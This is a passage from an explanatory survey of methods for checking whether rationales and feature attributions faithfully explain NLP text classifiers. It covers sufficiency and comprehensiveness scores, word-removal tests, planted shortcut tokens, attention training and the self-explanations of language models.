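This does not necessarily mean that the simpler models reason more like people. A model that gives its label a probability of 0.65 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty one will rarely have a sufficiency below 0.85, because removing words usually lowers that probability by at most 0.15. Comprehensiveness showed the opposite pattern, with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low scores for the simpler models.

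Before normalization, the nearly empty rationales of harmless comments in WikiAttack had higher sufficiency for RoBERTa than the rationales of personal attacks. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty input, so an empty rationale preserves that prediction almost perfectly. After normalization, sufficiency for harmless comments was much lower.

Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy, since a model can lose confidence without changing its answer. When RoBERTa saw only the marked words, its accuracy clearly dropped on e-SNLI, where sufficiency was 0.77, but increased on MultiRC, where sufficiency was 0.85. After they retrained RoBERTa on marked words alone, its accuracy on such input improved in four of the six datasets, most clearly in e-SNLI. Some of the apparent insufficiency therefore came from the unfamiliar form of the input, not from missing evidence.

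The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had settled, so two equally accurate versions of a model can score differently against the same rationales.

#### Removing marked words at random

The random-deletion experiments that revealed redundancy in film reviews and dependence in e-SNLI used both measures. Each word deleted from the marked part of the text was added to the unmarked part. The table shows how Carton and colleagues interpreted how quickly each measure fell.

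| Property of the rationale | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity (few wasted words) | Fast | Fast |
| Redundancy | Slowly | Fast |
| Irrelevance | Slowly | Slowly |
| Dependence between words | Fast | Slowly |

The first classifier in the invented example shows why redundancy produces this pattern. Removing "moving" from the rationale hardly changes sufficiency, because "superb" still supports the prediction. But "moving" is then part of the remaining text and supports the prediction there, so comprehensiveness falls quickly.

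The three classification datasets fit the redundancy pattern, and MultiRC and e-SNLI mostly fit the dependence pattern. FEVER is harder to classify because both measures fell quickly. Carton and colleagues call this a sign of irrelevance, but according to their own table it indicates brevity.

#### What sufficiency measures

In their 2025 study of sufficiency, Kamp and colleagues argue that the measure mainly captures the effect of the *unmarked* words. In one SST example, the model was more confident of the positive label when given only the rationale, "the greatest family-oriented", than when given the full text, because the rest of the excerpt lowered its confidence.

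In one study, researchers fine-tuned four language models of similar size on six datasets. Across tasks, BERT's confidence tended to fall when its input was only the rationale, the words people had marked, while ModernBERT's tended to rise. The same marked words can therefore look insufficient for one model and more than sufficient for another. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how easily a model could learn to identify the marked words, and a good sufficiency score did not predict that training on the rationales would improve classification.

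### How removing words can mislead

Tests based on removal avoid human judgment, but they also have problems. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that gives a positive output if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one leaves the output positive, so the test counts whichever feature the evaluator removes first as useless.

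Some evaluators remove words and retrain the model on the shortened texts, so that its training data resembles the texts it is tested on. But the retrained model may reach the same accuracy by using a different feature. The evaluators would then wrongly reject an attribution that was correct for the original model.

Ju and colleagues make a more basic objection. Removing a word and recording the change in output is itself an attribution method, so the test measures how well two attribution methods agree. They demonstrated this with three methods on SST-2:

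- Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the prediction.
- Marg replaces a word with alternatives that BERT considers likely in that position.
- HEDGE scores a group of words by replacing all the others with a blank padding token.

They then evaluated the methods with three ways of changing the text. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Change to the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
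|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top-scoring words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the top-scoring words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace low-scoring words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each of the three methods scored highest on the test that most resembled its own procedure. A researcher could make any of them look best by choosing how to change the text, so scoring highest on a single removal test is weak evidence of faithfulness.

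Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero instead of deleting whole words. The higher a word's attribution score, the more of its embedding they erased when testing comprehensiveness, and the less they erased when testing sufficiency. This method uses the scores of all the words and doesn't require choosing k.

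They judged each measure by how often it rated a real attribution method above random scores, averaged over five methods and four datasets.

| Measure | Whole words removed | Embeddings partly erased |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Normalized sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Partial erasure did better than the standard measures, which scored the real method higher in fewer than half of the comparisons. Ties, which do not count in the method's favor, may explain part of this because both standard measures cut off negative values. But even the best measure scored the real method higher only 53% of the time. Either the measures are very noisy or the attributions were often hardly more faithful than random scores, and the experiment does not show which.

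### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid both human judgment and removal by building a dataset in which they know what the model must use. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, do this with new tokens that never occur in the original texts:

1. Choose a rule. In the simplest version, the token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1, whatever else the text contains.
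2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule. Add these texts to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the combined data and another on the original data only.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the planted tokens.
5. Check whether each attribution method gives those tokens the highest scores.

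Step 4 verifies that the model learned the rule. On three datasets of film reviews and toxic comments, models trained on the combined data had at least 99.7% accuracy on the planted texts, while those trained on the original data had 50%. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions of the models trained on the combined data.

Bastings and colleagues also tested harder rules, including one where a token determines the label only if a second special token is present, and another where the order of two tokens determines the label. They scored methods by precision at k, where k is the known number of planted tokens, and by how far down the ranking the last planted token appeared. Some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did poorly even on simple rules, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. The choice of baseline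 and other details could significantly change a method's performance.

#### Labels that depend only on articles

A model trained on the data that Bastings and colleagues built still learns ordinary sentiment from the original texts. Zhou and colleagues prevented this by assigning labels at random to 12,000 beer reviews, so the original wording had no connection to the labels. They then changed every article to "the" in positively labeled reviews and to "a" in negatively labeled ones. Any model with high accuracy must therefore use the articles.

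Zhou and colleagues' network with attention was over 97% accurate, but it gave the articles only 8.6% of its attention. The articles made up 7.9% of the words, so this was barely better than an even spread. They also tested models that select words first and classify from those alone. Most of these models found the articles almost perfectly, so the task was possible.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of the review determined the label. When these were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, while the uninformative articles in the first half received about 12.6%. Anyone who used these weights to debug the model would look at the uninformative articles about as often as the informative ones.

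A human-annotated benchmark could not have revealed that the model relied on "the". An annotator asked to justify a positive label would mark praise for the beer, not "the", so a perfectly faithful method would have scored close to zero.

#### What planted cues leave out

Tests with planted cues provide strong evidence that an attribution method can miss a decisive word. They are less informative about how the method will perform on ordinary text, where evidence is often spread over many words and varies in strength. An inserted token with a fixed meaning is a much clearer signal than a hesitant final paragraph, so a method could find every planted token and still explain sentiment in ordinary text badly.

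However, real shortcuts can resemble planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Their test is fairly realistic for finding this kind of shortcut. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on a known cue and check that their chosen method finds it before they use the method on the real model.

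Planted cues do not give a full ranking either. With two planted tokens in a 200-token review, the reference orders 396 of 19,900 token pairs, or 2%. Unlike with a human mask, the evaluator can trust those 396 pairs, because no overlooked word can be as decisive as the planted ones.

### Training attention to match people

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) combined human rationales with a planted cue. They trained BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, to classify texts while matching their attention to the words people had marked. For comparison, they trained other copies to match their attention to randomly selected words.

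On ordinary sentiment, hate speech and stance datasets, training attention on random words often improved classification as much as training it on human rationales. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that both mainly add noise, which keeps the model from memorizing its training data. In a test with shuffled labels, where a model can only memorize, both kinds of training slowed memorization in much the same way.

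Across models, agreement between attention and human marks was uncorrelated with agreement between SHAP and human marks. Either the training had changed the attention weights with little effect on how the models made predictions, or SHAP failed to detect the change.

To plant the cue, they changed the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews. They replaced all periods and question marks with exclamation points in the positive ones, and all periods and exclamation points with question marks in the negative ones. The table gives F1 scores on three test sets when 75% of the training reviews contained the cue. In the "reversed" set, the punctuation points to the wrong label. For each model, the table shows one of several measures of the mismatch in attention.

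| Model | Attention trained on | Cue present | Cue reversed | Normal punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BERT | Random words | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| BERT | Human rationales | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa | Random words | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| DeBERTa | Human rationales | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

Training on human rationales taught BERT much more about sentiment, as its score on normal punctuation shows, and made DeBERTa follow the reversed cue less often. This supports Resck and colleagues' view that training on rationales can change a model's decisions as well as its explanations.

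But BERT still got almost every reversed review wrong. Training had shifted its attention towards the words people marked, but punctuation still determined its prediction when the two conflicted. A high agreement score for its attention would therefore have been misleading. The SHAP explanations did not show the reduced reliance on punctuation either, although it was obvious from the models' predictions.

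### Explanations from the model itself

A language model can also explain its answer by listing the words that support it. Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared such self-explanations with human rationales and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*. They tested four models (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral) on film-review excerpts in English, Danish and Italian, and on English news articles about forced labor.

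When there was no limit on how many words the models could list, they returned about 80% of each film excerpt, whereas people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore limited the models to the number of words people had marked in each excerpt, and took the same number of top-scoring words from LRP.

On the English excerpts, self-explanations from three of the models agreed with people at a Cohen's κ of 0.53 to 0.60, while Mixtral's agreed at 0.32 to 0.35. LRP's agreement with people was near zero in most cases. On the news articles, agreement between people and self-explanations ranged from 0.06 to 0.16 for abuse of vulnerability and from 0.24 to 0.44 for physical and sexual violence. LRP's agreement with people was again close to zero.

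Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness by masking the selected words and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. On this test, the large difference between self-explanations and LRP disappeared. Each was more faithful for some models and tasks, and they were comparable overall. Human rationales did about as well as either, even though the annotators had never seen the models. Explanations with a κ of 0.5 or more were therefore not clearly more faithful.

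The masking test may not have been sensitive enough to find one. LRP usually scored the task instructions higher than the review or article, and masking the words it selected had limited effect. The usual problems with removing words also apply. Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for text classification, but their results support this more strongly for plausibility than for faithfulness.

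Brandl and Eberle's results conflict with a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues, cited by Kamp and colleagues, in which feature attributions were both more faithful than self-explanations and closer to human rationales. The models Brandl and Eberle tested are also several generations old. A stricter test would use questions like the "Accra" example, for which the evaluator knows what decided the answer. If the model then listed other words as its reasons, the evaluator would know the explanation was wrong, even if those words looked sensible.
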